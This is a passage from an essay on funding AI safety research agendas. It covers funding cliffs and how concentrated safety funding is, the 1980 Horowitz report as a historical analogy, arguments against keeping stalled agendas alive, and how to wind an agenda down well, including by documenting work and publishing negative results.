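This loss of funding was unrelated to the quality of the research. Some grantees lost money they had planned to spend. Others had received theirs but could not safely use it, because a bankruptcy court can order recipients to return recent payments. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, decided to return $1.25 million. Open Philanthropy, the field's other very large donor, invited affected grantees in its areas to apply for help, which reduced the harm but left some of them more dependent on it.

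The keep-alive rule is useful when a stalled agenda faces such a funding cliff, because a rescuer may have to choose quickly among many applicants. The rescuer can ask which groups would be expensive to rebuild and which could pause for a few months. A rescue need not restore every grant in full. Groups that can apply for funding for other kinds of work, as British AI researchers could in the 1970s, need help less urgently.

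AI safety funding is still concentrated. When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it was by far the field's largest philanthropic funder. Government money has grown, and in February 2026 an alignment fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute reached £27 million. But OpenAI supplied part of that money, so the fund isn't fully independent of AI developers. Developers also pay for many of the largest safety teams, but they don't publish full accounts of what those teams cost, so any estimate of each funder's share is rough.

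Relying on one funder makes an agenda vulnerable to a mistaken decision to wind it down, as well as to a sudden loss of funding. If an agenda has five funders and one loses interest, the other four can disagree and keep funding it.

### The Horowitz report

American conservative foundations faced a similar choice in 1980, after years of funding legal organisations that achieved little. The Scaife Foundation commissioned a review from Michael Horowitz, a lawyer, which many other conservative donors and activists read. Open Philanthropy's account of this episode relies mainly on a 2008 history by the political scientist Steven Teles.

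The foundations had mostly supported law firms organised by region. These firms depended on local businessmen, who tended to drop their free-market principles when government intervention would help their own companies. The firms could slow their liberal opponents but had no detailed programme of their own.

Horowitz criticised almost every part of this system. He wanted lawyers to specialise by issue, work mainly near Washington and depend less on business. He thought conservatives needed a moral case that would appeal to young lawyers, and should compete for them in universities. He urged funders to invest in a long contest of ideas and spend less on ineffective activities that were easy to count, such as filing briefs in other people's cases.

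Many foundations withdrew money from the work he had criticised. By the 1990s they had moved it to organisations that followed his approach, including a second generation of law firms and the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers and students. Two of the new firms, founded in 1989 and 1991, brought a series of important cases to the Supreme Court, a record that none of the earlier firms had come close to matching.

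The review worked because funders were willing to hear that their strategy was failing and then acted on what they heard. They stopped funding particular organisations but kept pursuing the same goal. Teles notes that the change came from new organisations, and that the old ones changed much later, if at all. This is a reason to consider funding a new group to work on the same question when a safety agenda stalls.

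Teles also found that the successful funders made many different bets and learned from the results. They judged these bets mostly through people they knew and trusted, because the goals were too long-term to measure. Relying on trusted contacts is riskier in research, because an agenda can attract able people and still be wrong, while a legal movement can succeed by recruiting them and winning cases. Those contacts may all share the same mistake, so a review of an AI safety agenda should include sceptics from neighbouring fields. The legal movement is also a single success, and American politics moved to the right in the same years, which must have helped it.

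### The case against rescue

Grants that keep stalled agendas alive can together cost more than they save. A funder who supports ten such agendas at $0.6 million each spends $6 million a year. If each has a 5 per cent chance of becoming productive and would cost $8 million to restart, the expected saving is only $4 million. The other $2 million could have paid for work with better prospects.

The loss of talent may be larger. A researcher who spends five years on a weak agenda is unavailable for other safety work, and a young one may learn methods that nobody else wants. Myers's results suggest that scientists are reluctant to change topics even when offered money. A grant that lets them stay can therefore delay a change that would benefit them and the field.

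Funders may already withdraw too late more often than too early. In the biomedical subfields that Kang and colleagues studied, new grants usually continued after other scientists had lost interest. The people who know an agenda best often depend on it for their salaries. A surviving agenda can also give outsiders the false impression that someone has its problem under control.

These arguments are strongest against open-ended support. A funder can limit the damage by setting an end date and writing down at the start what result would justify renewal. Someone who does not depend on the agenda should judge whether it has met that condition. These safeguards don't help much if the funder has misjudged the agenda's odds of success, and for the most speculative agendas nobody can estimate those odds well.

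### How to close an agenda well

Advance notice that funding will end matters most to the people involved. Ernst von Glasersfeld got none from the Air Force. Six months' or a year's warning would let researchers finish experiments and look for jobs, let students complete their degrees, and give other funders time to decide whether to take over.

A final grant should pay for the work of closing the agenda as well as for salaries. Researchers need time to document their code, store data and trained models where others can find them, and record which approaches they tried and why each failed. Cammarata's main idea about how neurons grow first appeared in a subsection of a forgotten 2021 paper, and it was still available when better tools arrived. Outsiders can't return to unpublished work in this way, including much of MIRI's work after 2018.

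Good records can change whether a funder should keep a team together. Suppose the team costs $0.6 million a year, and a final grant would pay for records that lower the cost of a restart from $8 million to $5 million. With a 10 per cent yearly chance of success, the records reduce the expected saving from keeping the team together from $0.8 million a year to $0.5 million. That is less than the team costs, so the funder should wind the agenda down, whereas without the records it should keep paying the team.

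Negative results deserve publication even when they disappoint the people who produced them. Kantamneni and colleagues repeatedly saw sparse autoencoders do well at first, then lose their advantage when the team worked hard to improve a simpler method. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they wrote that they had wanted the autoencoders to do better, but had realized that "a rigorous negative is still an important contribution". A major machine learning conference accepted their paper. DeepMind's team published its results as informal notes because it did not think they suited a paper. An editor at LessWrong featured the post partly because it reported failures.

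DeepMind's notes are a good model for a closing report. They describe the tests in enough detail for others to challenge them, as Marks did, and list the uses that survived and the developments that might bring the team back. A funder could pay a former member of a closed team to check for such developments a few days each year, at a tiny fraction of the cost of keeping the whole team.
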